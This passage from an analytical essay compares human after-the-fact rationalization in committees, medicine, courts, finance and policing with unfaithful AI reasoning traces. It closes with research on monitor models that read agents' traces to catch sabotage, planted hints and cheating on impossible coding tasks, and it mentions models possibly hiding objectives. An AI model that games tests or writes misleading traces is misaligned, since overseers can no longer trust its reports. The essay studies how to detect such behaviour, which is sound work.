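Šekrst and Geld argue that this rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second could be false with little or no effect on the score. If the tool described an agent's activations as "candidate recommended by a senior colleague", the company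 would learn that the agent had registered the referral, but not whether the referral decided the ranking.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details, and they checked their main findings by other methods. They also report that an automated auditor using the tool, without seeing the training data, found the cause of a hidden flaw they had planted in a model. The descriptions can therefore suggest what to investigate. Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are hardest where they matter most, such as when a model may be hiding an objective that nobody planted.

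### How far the likeness goes

People and models can both explain what they did by describing a conventional method they didn't use. Both also write out reasoning for answers they already have. Kang and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers what 4 + 7 is and writes down the steps only because a teacher asked to see them. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist points out that people accept incomplete explanations from each other, and asks why anyone would expect more from models. One reason is that researchers already depend on traces being more complete than that. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and it labeled 21.7 percent as relying on the trace as an account of how the model works.

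A person has to rely on memory, while a model can reread whatever text the software has kept. But that text may never have included the cause, as in the addition example. Similarly, the shovel patient could see which card he had chosen but apparently not the picture that had prompted the choice.

A model can rationalize without the motive people often have to give respectable reasons. Cox and colleagues suggest that rationalizing is efficient for a model that is already confident, because working out the answer again would waste effort. Training may add something like a social motive if it rewards reasoning that people like to read. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest this may explain why distilled models, which skip that kind of training, depend more on their traces.

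A model's trace influences its answer, so even a rationalization can affect the result, whereas the chair's letter to Arya came too late to affect the hiring decision. If an agent leans toward Tim because of the referral and writes that Arya's background is unclear, that sentence may lower her ranking further.

Finally, an investigator can rerun a model's decision but not a committee's. If she had the original input and access to the model's internal numbers, she could run the ranking with and without the referral line, and use a probe to check whether Tim was already ahead when the trace began. For a closed model, she would need help from the developer, who would need to have kept the same version. Even with these tests, she might not be able to tell whether the line made a difference in the run that rejected Arya.

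## Field studies of how organizations account for decisions

To learn how committees decide, researchers have watched them at work, read their files and interviewed their members. They have done this in companies, hospitals and courts, where decisions affect money, careers and patients. They usually can't introduce an influence on a decision themselves, so they have to infer what produced it from the order of events and from what people tell them.

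### Making sense of events afterwards

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick argued that people in organizations often act first and work out afterwards what they were doing, a process he called sensemaking. Suppose a hospital manager merges two wards because three nurses have quit. The merged ward runs well, and a year later she describes the merger as the first step toward integrated care. She then hires staff to fit that plan, so her explanation shapes later decisions even though it didn't produce the first one. Dwyer, Hardy and Maguire (2021), in *Post-Inquiry Sensemaking*, explain that on this view people look for an explanation plausible enough to let them continue their work.

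Weick claims that sometimes nobody had a clear reason at the time, and that a string of small steps becomes "the decision" only when someone retells it. This goes further than saying that people forget or hide their reasons, because better notes couldn't have recorded a reason that didn't exist.

Much of the research on sensemaking relies on interviews held after the event, which is a problem for a theory about how people reconstruct events. Dwyer, Hardy and Maguire studied emergency managers in the Australian state of Victoria, where bushfires killed 173 people in February 2009. A public inquiry reported in July 2010 and made 67 recommendations. The researchers interviewed 62 managers and specialists in 2014 and identified four overlapping phases in how the interviewees had come to understand the inquiry's main recommendation. The phases are based on memories up to four years old, and the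 interviewees may have made the sequence neater than it was.

Inquiries can also make events look neater than they were. Dwyer and colleagues review earlier research in which inquiry members typically write an authoritative account that plausibly explains what went wrong, which helps restore public confidence. The members are more independent than the people they investigate, but they too have a reason to prefer a clear story.

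To find out how much people's stories change, a researcher has to ask the same people during and after the event. In *Making sense of organizational change*, Gover and Duxbury (2018) interviewed 26 hospital employees at three points during a major reorganization. They compared what each employee thought of the changes at the time with how that employee later looked back on them. They constructed four typical narratives from the patterns they found, so no single shift, such as growing more bitter or more forgiving, describes the whole group.

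Most of the employees did not find the reorganization markedly negative, although earlier research had mostly described such changes as bad experiences. Hindsight may explain some of the negative accounts in that research, or this hospital may have handled the change unusually well. Most of the employees presumably hadn't chosen the reorganization, so the study is only indirect evidence about how managers explain their own decisions. Even where someone's two accounts differ, the earlier one could be less accurate, since people may not know much about a reorganization while it is happening.

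### Why organizations gather information and commission analysis

In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March reported, based on other researchers' field studies, that organizations collected a lot of information that had little bearing on any decision. Organizations asked for reports, ignored them, and then complained that they didn't have enough information. After largely making a decision, they gathered or interpreted much of the information that justified it. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that organizations gather information to make decisions.

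Feldman and March argued that information works partly as a signal. Most people can't directly judge whether a manager decides well, but they can see whether she asked for studies. According to a summary on the management blog Eight to Late (2012), people treat the volume of information as a measure of the decision-maker's competence. If the hiring committee settles on Tim and then orders a skills assessment of both candidates before sending the offer letter, the file will look more thorough, and its dates won't show that the decision came first.

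Feldman and March also offered less cynical explanations. When a decision fails, critics can always name a study the manager should have commissioned, but they rarely complain that she commissioned too many. Organizations also monitor their surroundings without a particular decision in mind, so an unread report may have been a sensible precaution. They didn't establish how common each explanation is.

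For her 1989 paper "In Search of Rationality", Ann Langley studied who commissioned formal analysis in three organizations, and why. She found four kinds of purpose: to get information, to communicate with and persuade others, to direct and control what others did, and for symbolic effect. She argued that organizations would need much less analysis if decision makers could carry out their decisions alone and didn't have to convince anyone.

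A study commissioned after one person has made a decision can still inform others who haven't. Suppose a division head has already decided to build a factory and orders a feasibility study to persuade the board. For her the study is a rationalization, because it had no part in her decision. For the board, it may be the main evidence, and a director can find flaws in it. Langley (1991), in *Formal analysis and strategic decision making*, concludes that analysis and social interaction are closely tied in decision-making, and that a greater need for social interaction may create a greater need for analysis.

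Her data also suggest that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis. As she notes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, this analysis sometimes has little effect on the decision. She acknowledges that other researchers have argued the opposite, that formal analysis is better suited to situations with little conflict. If she is right, an auditor should be more careful with a thick file than a thin one, because a thick file may mean that people disagreed about the decision.

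Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008), in *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie*, describe a research lab where justifying projects after the fact had become routine. Sogenious Labs, as they call it, was the American outpost of a French industrial group. Its engineers mostly started projects that suited their own tastes, then searched the group's two hundred business units for a problem each project could be said to solve and a friendly manager who would sign for it in the annual report.

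When headquarters ordered the lab to align its research with the market, the engineers spent two weeks making slides. They combined old slides with new ones, mixed finished work with work in progress, and grouped themselves into five departments that matched the parent company's five lines of business. Statistics from the company's internal website showed that they rushed to look up the right jargon. The engineers didn't challenge each other's exaggerations, because anyone who did could have been challenged in return. Visiting executives praised the reorganization as a model for other subsidiaries, and the engineers went back to their old projects.

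A Chinese subsidiary then copied the plan from the slides and actually carried it out, apparently with success. The subsidiary thus got a decent design for its lab from a justification that had misdescribed the original one. Cushman's defense of rationalization would predict this kind of benefit.

This case may be unusual, since researchers have good reason to write up a vivid case rather than a lab whose slides matched its work. Abrahamson and Beaumard also knew how the reorganization ended when they wrote about it, which made it easier to see it as "doomed from the start". And they relied partly on what employees told them, so an engineer who had come to think the exercise was silly may have remembered being more cynical about it than he was.

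### Emergency doctors' notes

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing a professional's record with what an observer saw and heard. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, did this in two American emergency departments. Observers followed nine resident physicians (licensed doctors still training in their specialty) through 180 patient visits, making audio recordings and ticking off each part of the physical examination on a checklist. The researchers told the doctors that they were studying how doctors take histories and examine patients, but did not mention that they would check the notes.

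An emergency doctor's note normally includes a review of symptoms, which covers up to 14 body systems, such as the heart, the skin and the digestive tract. The typical note covered all 14, while the typical recording contained questions or remarks about five. The recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 symptom entries (38.5 percent). Observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 physical examination entries that they could have verified (53.2 percent).

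More than half of the notes used a stock phrase saying all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they excluded that phrase, the share of confirmed symptom entries rose to 54.2 percent. This is a fairer test of what the doctors specifically recorded, though nearly half of those entries still had no support.

The table shows how many of the recorded examinations the observers could not confirm. Most of these were of body parts that had little to do with the patient's complaint.

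| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal, urinary or genital problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Most of the observers were students, who may have missed quick or subtle examinations, and doctors could have gone back to patients without an observer, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat higher. But the observers confirmed 52 of 55 abdominal examinations in patients with abdominal or similar complaints. Unless ear, nose and throat examinations are much harder to see, the observers can't have missed them nearly often enough to explain how few they confirmed.

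The researchers point to two likely causes. Since 1995, US government health insurance rules have tied payment to what the doctor documents, which rewards long notes. Electronic records also fill in standard text, so a doctor can record a normal ear exam with a click, or fail to delete one that the software inserted. Each doctor's notes were about as accurate at one hospital as at the other, which suggests that habit mattered more than local pressure, though both hospitals were in the same training program. Notes written with a scribe's help were about as accurate as the rest.

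Berdahl and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of templates, workload and the delay before the doctor finished the note. They also had data from only nine doctors. Three others withdrew their data, citing privacy, when they learned the study's real purpose, and their notes may have been less accurate.

Most of these false entries, such as "ears normal" in the note of a patient with stomach pain, don't explain a decision, so they aren't rationalizations. But they could easily be mistaken for rationalizations later. Suppose the doctor sends the patient home, the patient gets worse, and the hospital defends the discharge by citing a complete and normal examination. A lawyer who discovers that half of the examination never took place may conclude that the doctor invented those findings to justify the discharge, when the template had added them before anyone questioned the decision. An observer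 who records only what the doctor did can show that the entry is false but not why it is there.

### Surgeons' notes and video

Surgeons who remove a gallbladder through small cuts work from a camera image, so researchers can record the operation and compare the video with the surgeon's note. *Operative notes do not reflect reality in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Wauben and colleagues, 2011) reports this comparison for 125 operations at seven Dutch hospitals. The researchers checked which steps in the national guideline appeared in each record, so the result isn't the share of entries that were confirmed, as it was for the emergency doctors.

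The videos showed more of the steps than the notes did. One of the most important gaps was the "critical view of safety", in which the surgeon exposes the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder to make sure they are the right ones before cutting them. Surgeons were better at reporting accidents. They punctured the gallbladder and spilled bile in 31 patients, and this appeared in both records for 29 of them. Gallstones also spilled in 15 cases, and this appeared in both records for 11. This doesn't look like systematic concealment, since a surgeon protecting herself would leave out the puncture sooner than a routine safety check.

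Poor memory can't be the whole explanation for the gaps either. For *Differences Between Attendings’ and Residents’ Operative Notes for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Wauben, Goossens and Lange (2013) sent surgeons footage of three operations and asked them to write the notes. The surgeons could watch everything they were describing and had no mistakes of their own to hide, but all of the notes lacked information about complications. Residents included more items than senior surgeons, so experience may teach surgeons which details they can skip.

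*A comparison between real-time intraoperative voice dictation and the operative report* tested whether surgeons produce better notes when they dictate while operating. It covered 79 gallbladder operations at four Dutch centers and is a rare direct comparison of a contemporaneous account with a later one. The table shows how often each account described a step adequately.

| Step | Dictated during surgery | Written afterwards |
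|---|---|---|
| Freeing the duct and artery on all sides | 61.0% | 32.5% |
| Cutting the duct | 77.9% | 100% |
| Separating the gallbladder from the liver | 68.8% | 98.7% |

Across all steps, reports dictated during surgery did not differ significantly from those dictated afterward. Surgeons who dictated as they worked were more likely to describe a delicate step that they tended to leave out when dictating later. They were less likely to mention steps that any surgeon would know had happened, perhaps because they were busy doing them. These figures measure completeness, so a fluent but false description would also have counted as adequate.

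Video recordings also have gaps. In a small study of bowel cancer surgery, *Imaging for Quality Control*, the recordings adequately showed how surgeons inserted their instruments in 12 of 15 cases, compared with 10 of 32 notes from earlier patients. But they adequately showed how surgeons dealt with the blood vessels in only 40 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for the earlier notes. A reviewer who assumed the video was complete could therefore have accused a surgeon of inventing a step that was performed but not recorded.

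### A court where a model writes the reasons

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen, China, that uses a language model to write judicial opinions, arguably the first court in the world to do so systematically. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning to produce the final judgment.

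The city's courts introduced the system for all civil and commercial cases in June 2024 and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026), a newspaper report on the courts' own white paper, reports that the system had helped to draft 678,000 documents by the end of August 2026. The judge must decide the facts, the applicable law and the outcome before the model drafts the document, and the model is not allowed to generate a verdict without those decisions.

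This sequence follows from a rule meant to keep judges responsible. According to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI must never replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. If the judge must decide first, the model can only add to the reasons afterwards. Liu and Li expect the pattern to last even as models improve, because judges will remain accountable for judgments.

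A model in this position resembles the speaking half of the split-brain patient who explained the shovel. It has access to the verdict and any grounds the judge entered, but not to a dislike of the defendant that the judge didn't enter or didn't notice. The model's reasoning trace wouldn't reveal that dislike either, because it would record how the model wrote the opinion, not how the judge reached the verdict. The judge then reads a fluent argument for what she already believes and may come to regard it as her own reasoning. By Schwitzgebel's definition, she would then be rationalizing with arguments the model supplied.

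The judge may also never discover that an opinion "won't write", because a language model can produce an argument for almost anything. Liu and Li warn that the exchange may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believed. This would fit the earlier experiment, in which bias grew when someone else was to write the reasons. Their test on real judges produced mixed evidence, so the danger remains plausible but unproven.

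A heavy workload makes careful revision harder. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three every working day and 50 percent more than the year before. The white paper also reports that the appeal rate fell by 48 percent and the rate at which higher courts overturned judgments or sent them back by 65 percent, and it credits management reforms as well as AI. Better decisions would lower both rates, but more persuasive reasons for the same decisions might also lower them.

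Liu argues that courts do better to build and supervise such a system than to let judges use chatbots on their own, as 吴 reports. That seems right as far as it goes, because a judge who privately asks a chatbot for arguments leaves the court with no record.

The model may also influence a case before the judge decides it. The Shenzhen system summarizes the file and proposes the disputed issues before the hearing, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes it as providing input during trials. If a summary leaves out a witness, the omission could affect the verdict without appearing in the reasons. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes a more direct influence, in which judges in China's "smart courts" start from an outcome that software recommends and then search for precedents to justify it. Their opinions would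 then conceal the software's part in the decision. This differs from the procedure that Liu and Li describe, where the model writes the opinion and what may be concealed is the judge's real grounds.

The Shenzhen system logs its own analysis and the points at which judges make decisions. If the log is complete, it could show that a judge entered her verdict before the model began drafting, and comparing the draft with the final judgment would show what she changed. If she changed nothing, she may have agreed with the whole draft, or she may have lacked the time to revise it.

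## What changed when institutions had to keep records at the time

Unlike the Shenzhen courts, many institutions kept no independent record of when people made decisions until a new rule or a scandal forced them to start. If the change came on a known date, researchers can compare what people did before and after it. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments because other things may have changed around the same time, but they cover real decisions by people who had something to lose.

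### Stock options dated with hindsight

A stock option lets an executive buy shares in her company later at a fixed price. Companies usually set it at the market price on the day of the grant, partly because accounting and tax rules favored options with no built-in profit. Suppose the board approves a grant when the shares cost $30, but the paperwork gives a date three weeks earlier, when they cost $20. The executive has gained $10 a share on the day she gets the option, and the company's accounts don't show it.

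In a 2003 complaint against the software company Peregrine Systems, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that an administrator looked back over the weeks between board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price and declared that day the grant date. Like many rationalizations, a false date of this kind serves to make a decision look proper. Researchers can test a date against share prices, but they have no equally convenient way to test a reason.

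In 2005, Erik Lie examined 5,977 option grants to chief executives. Heron and Lie (2006) recount in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* that share prices tended to fall just before the official grant date and rise just after it. Even the part of the movement that came from the market as a whole followed this pattern. An executive may know that her company is about to announce good news, but is unlikely to know that the whole market is about to rise. Lie concluded that, unless executives could forecast the market, someone must have chosen the dates afterwards.

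Before August 29, 2002, executives often didn't have to report a grant until 45 days after the end of the company's fiscal year. From that date, they had to report it to the SEC within two business days. Heron and Lie compared grants at large companies in the 32 months before the change and the 27 months after it. They left out grants that fell on the same date every year, which are hard to backdate. They then split all the later grants, including those at smaller companies, by how quickly the executive filed. The table shows how far share prices moved beyond what the researchers expected from the market's movement.

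| Grants | 30 trading days up to the grant | 30 trading days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies, before the rule | −5.61% | +3.67% |
| Large companies, after the rule | −1.03% | +0.99% |
| After the rule, filed within one day | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| After the rule, filed after two days | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| After the rule, filed after three days | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| After the rule, filed later still | −3.14% | +7.31% |

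Most of the pattern disappeared at large companies. Among executives who filed within a day, what remained was too small to distinguish from chance.

The scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made investors more suspicious by then, and that alone might have discouraged backdating, but it doesn't explain why the pattern grew with each day of delay. Older theories held that executives timed their grants well or that companies held back good news until after a grant. These don't explain it either, because neither effect should depend on when the form reached the SEC.

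The late filers are not a fair comparison group, though. Someone who decides in late September to date a grant to early September has to file late, so late filing is partly a result of backdating as well as an opportunity for it. The result for smaller companies is also hard to interpret. Their shares still rose 3.85 percent in the 30 days after a grant under the new rule, about as much as large companies' shares had risen under the old one, but the study has no earlier figure for smaller companies.

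In a later paper, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was. If nobody manipulated the dates, a company's shares should do worse after a grant than before it about half the time. If shares always do better after a manipulated grant, the share of manipulated grants is

p = 1 − 2q

where q is the share of all grants after which the stock did worse. For example, if the stock did worse after 43 of 100 grants, someone probably manipulated about 14 of them. For grants at the market price with no regular schedule, the estimate fell from 23.0 percent before the rule to 10.0 percent after it. Under the new rule, it was 7.0 percent for grants filed on time and 19.9 percent for those filed late.

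The formula also counts other kinds of manipulation, such as granting options just before good news. Those other kinds seem to have been rare, since the estimate for grants filed within one day was 0.3 percent. Like the experiment on the general's appeal, the estimate doesn't identify individual cases, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as board minutes, to accuse a particular executive.

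After the public outcry over backdating, many companies began to schedule option grants in advance, which made it harder to choose a favorable date. *Right on Schedule* (2018) reports that some chief executives then pushed down the share price shortly before the scheduled day. The recorded grant dates were accurate, but the executives still got options with a low exercise price.

The two-day deadline may also have reduced research spending at some companies after the SEC extended it to executives' gifts of stock made from February 27, 2023 (*Don't Forget the Gifts!*, 2023). Donors can often deduct the shares' market value on the day of the gift, so they gain from giving when the price is high. Jenkins (2026), in *Insider Reporting of Gifts*, quotes a study of companies whose executives had tended to give stock on days of unusually high prices. After the reform, these companies cut spending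 on research and development compared with others. The study's explanation is that executives had less reason to support risky projects once they could no longer time their gifts. This is only one study, but it suggests that a record-keeping rule can have effects that a search for false dates would miss.

### Heart trials with outcomes named in advance

A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and cholesterol. If the drug lowers only blood pressure, researchers who didn't commit to a main outcome in advance can write the paper as though blood pressure had been the point of the trial. The data may be accurate and the analysis competent, but the stated purpose is a rationalization. It also misleads readers about how easily the result could have arisen by chance, because a trial that measures many outcomes is more likely to find a benefit by luck.

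A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers have to name a trial's primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. None of the 30 had been registered before publication. All 25 trials published from 2000 onward had been, and only two (8 percent) found such a benefit. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in two thousand.

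The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials' other results. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Including the two successes, which may overlap with those 12, researchers in 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have announced a benefit if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards. This is close to the 57 percent from before registration.

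Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. About 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo, so a shift toward comparing new drugs with existing ones doesn't explain the fall in positive results. Publication bias doesn't explain it either, because journals prefer positive results and researchers publish nearly all trials of this size anyway. Improvements in ordinary heart care, which would leave less for a new treatment to add, are harder to rule out. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing trials. Researchers had registered every later trial and none of the earlier ones, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall.

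The trials' dates also raise doubt about whether researchers chose their outcomes in advance. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000. The Women's Health Study, for example, started in 1991 and published its main results in 2005. Registration before publication shows only that the researchers named an outcome before they published. They may have named it after the trial started or after they had seen some results. Researchers in large trials often can't see the results until the end, so many of these plans may have been as good as ones made in advance, but the registry entry alone doesn't prove it.

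Deaths provide a rough check because researchers can't easily redefine them. Five of the earlier trials found that the treatment significantly reduced deaths from all causes, compared with at most one of the later trials. If choosing outcomes afterwards were the whole explanation, results for deaths should have changed much less than the others. They did change less, but the difference could easily be chance, since many early trials were too small to detect an effect on deaths or didn't report one. This is consistent with registration having mattered, but it doesn't rule out better heart care as an explanation.

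Before researchers registered their plans, an outsider usually had nothing to compare a paper with. A registered plan does little, though, unless someone compares it with the paper. Researchers can still present a secondary outcome as their main finding, and a reader who doesn't open the registry won't notice.

### Transcripts of the Federal Reserve's meetings

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s so that staff could write the minutes. Members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, they learned that staff had kept transcripts of nearly everything. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

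The effect of publication is unusually easy to isolate here because the record itself stayed much the same. The committee had always had a nearly word-for-word account of its meetings, but members now knew outsiders would read it. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, the first researchers to use this change, found in 2008 that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. Formal votes would have been a poor measure of disagreement, since members nearly always voted with Greenspan even when they had argued against him. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2017), Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to analyze what 19 members said in the four years before and after November 1993.

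Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually from material they had prepared. After the change, each member quoted about 53 percent more numbers in this part, up from roughly seven per meeting. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. After the change, members spoke at greater length in this part but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions. They seem to have read out prepared remarks more often and talked to each other less.

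Some of this might have happened anyway. The economy and economists' ideas about how to set interest rates both changed during those years. The Federal Reserve also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more, while changes in the economy or in editing should affect everyone about equally.

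Newer members used more figures and covered more topics than their experienced colleagues when discussing the economy. In policy discussions, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less language usually associated with dissent. Publication therefore seems to have made them both better prepared and more cautious. To compare these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up a speaker's topics. Newer members gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity.

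This conclusion seems reasonable but not certain. A member who quotes more figures may have studied the economy harder, or she may want future readers to think she did, as managers commission reports to look competent. Members' influence over topics is some evidence that they did prepare, because colleagues had little reason to follow up empty statistics, but it doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

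Members could also have moved their disagreements to private conversations. One former governor recalled that Greenspan visited governors in their offices before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis for the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately, and found stronger effects. Private conversations therefore probably don't explain the results, but a historian who relies on the transcripts may still miss arguments that governors settled beforehand.

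### New York police stops

US police may briefly detain someone if they can point to facts that suggest a crime. New York officers made nearly 700,000 such stops in 2011. They recorded each one on a form made up mostly of check boxes, which critics said gave too little information to show whether a stop was legal. Officers also had to describe the stop in their own notebooks, but normally nobody asked to see them.

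On March 5, 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to hand in a copy of those descriptions, including their reasons for each stop, at the end of every shift. The day before, lawyers suing the city had asked a court to require written justifications. The lawyers had wanted this for ten years and apparently didn't expect to get it, so officers are unlikely to have changed their behavior in advance.

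Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* uses records of almost 3.2 million stops from 2008 to 2015. About 830,000 were for suspected possession of an illegal weapon, so the officer's suspicion can be checked against what the search found. Before the order, officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in about 3.5 percent of these stops. On the day of the order, the rate rose by between 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

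The rate rose because officers made fewer stops, while the number of weapons they found didn't detectably change at first. Mummolo compared the hundred days on either side of the change and produced eight estimates of the drop, ranging from 31 to 121 weapon stops a day, though three of them could be due to chance. Officers seem to have given up mainly the stops least likely to find anything.

In interviews with six officers about two years after the order, several said they had expected supervisors to look for mistakes. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Not all six agreed, but the timing supports these accounts better than interviews alone could.

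The officers recorded the data themselves, so Mummolo also looked for signs that they had changed the paperwork instead of their behavior. If they had relabeled failed weapon stops, other kinds of stops should have become more common, but these declined too. Officers might also have left failed stops unreported. This would be riskier for those in uniform, because a person who complains can identify them, but the results for uniformed officers were nearly the same as for the whole force.

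A more serious objection is that any large fall in stops might improve the success rate, with or without written reasons, because officers would drop their weakest suspicions first. Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, found that officers' success rates generally rose when stops fell sharply in 2020, both at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. In New York, however, weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012 while the success rate stayed about the same, so the order probably did more than reduce the number of stops, such as making officers more selective. Mummolo can't say how long the effect lasted, because the city soon lost the lawsuit and got a new mayor and police commissioner. Officers also found fewer weapons in later years, perhaps partly because of the order, though homicides did not noticeably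 rise.

### Who fixed the record, and who would read it

One reading of these cases is that a record works when an outsider fixes its date or content and someone can compare it with what happened, but that people who write or speak for a known audience adapt what they say to that audience. The table compares each case with this reading.

| Case | What an outsider fixed | What someone could compare it with | Main change |
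|---|---|---|---|
| Stock options | The date the form arrived | Share prices | Less backdating |
| Heart trials | The date of the plan | The published paper | Fewer positive results |
| Federal Reserve | Nearly every word spoken | Little that would reveal private views | More figures, less dissent |
| Police stops | The deadline, at the end of each shift | Whether officers found a weapon | Fewer, more successful stops |

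Stock options are the best example. The company still chose which grant date to write on the form, but it couldn't choose when the SEC received it, so a false date could be at most a few days old unless the executive filed late. The filing deadline made false grant dates harder to use and easier to detect, but people adapted by filing late or moving the share price.

The heart trials fit too, if registration caused the fall in positive results. The outsider fixed only the date, and researchers wrote the plan themselves. They could have chosen an outcome that was easy to improve, but after registering the plan, they couldn't change the outcome without leaving a visible difference between the plan and the paper.

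The Federal Reserve's transcripts are good evidence of what members said, because staff recorded almost every word. Although they sound like the strongest of the four records, they aren't necessarily a faithful account of what members thought, because members chose their words knowing who would read them. The transcripts from before 1993, when members thought nobody would read them, may record their real disagreements more accurately.

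The police case contradicts the simple reading. Officers wrote their reasons in their own words for supervisors whose wishes they could guess, yet their decisions improved. The outcome may have depended on what the audience wanted and how hard that was to fake. An officer who expected to have to justify a stop could invent a better reason or skip the stop, and skipping it was easier and safer. To look well prepared, a new member of the rate-setting committee had to do some preparation, but she could avoid looking isolated just by keeping quiet. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people who expect to explain themselves think harder in some conditions and merely conform in others.

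None of these studies tested whether anyone's stated reasons were faithful. Mummolo counted weapons and did not analyze the officers' written descriptions. An officer who stopped a man partly because of his race could truthfully write that he saw a bulge in the man's jacket. As in the hiring experiments, detecting this requires comparing many cases. If officers find weapons less often on one racial group than on another, they are probably stopping that group on weaker grounds, whatever they wrote each time. Earlier researchers had found such gaps in New York, and Mummolo found no evidence that the written justifications closed them.

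## Agents' traces and logs checked against other evidence

Mummolo could compare New York officers' suspicions with what their searches found. AI agents write down far more of their reasoning than police officers do, but it also needs to be checked against other evidence. In controlled tests, researchers know from the set-up whether an agent misbehaved. After a real incident, they have to compare one record with another, or replay the agent's decisions to see what changes them.

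The monitor that reads these records is often another model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as typical for one leading model to review another's actions and reasoning. The monitor may not always have much reasoning to read, so it matters whether it could do its job with the actions alone.

### What a monitor gains from reading the trace

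In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how much an agent's trace helps a monitor judge whether the agent did something specific, such as sabotaging a piece of software. They gave the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, either the trace alone, or the tool calls, tool results and final answer without the trace, or everything together.

To grade the monitor's judgments, the researchers had to know the truth. In some tests they planted an influence, as in the hint test. In others they used math and physics problems that experts judged impossible to solve without certain theorems, so the monitor had to find one of those theorems in the record of a correct solution. In the rest they tried to make misconduct easy to recognize from the outcome. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the agent's program passes the task's tests anyway, the agent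 must have cheated.

The basic score is

g-mean² = share of misconduct caught × share of honest runs cleared

A monitor that catches 80 percent of misconduct and clears 90 percent of honest runs has a g-mean² of 0.72, the product of the two rates. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and flipping a coin scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues chose this measure because models misbehave at different rates, which distorts more common measures such as F1. A monitor that catches 99 percent of misconduct and clears 99 percent of honest runs has an F1 of 0.99 if half of all runs involve misconduct, but only 0.66 if one in a hundred does. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. This allows fair comparisons between models, but it hides the share of alarms that are false, which matters to anyone running a monitor. For this monitor, half of all alarms are false when one run in a hundred involves misconduct.

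The tests with planted influences need a further adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint changed. Suppose an agent follows a hint in 80 of 100 runs and guesses among four options in the other 20. It will give the hinted answer about 85 times, compared with about 25 times without the hint. A researcher who sees only these totals can attribute at least 60 of the 85 answers to the hint. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for catching influenced answers if it flags at least 60, so the monitor could miss 20 of the 80 influenced answers and still get full marks.

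Monitors given only actions got middling scores. Monitors given only the trace did significantly better, even without any tool calls, and monitors given everything generally did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, with the least informative traces of the models tested but relatively informative actions. Longer traces also tended to be easier to monitor.

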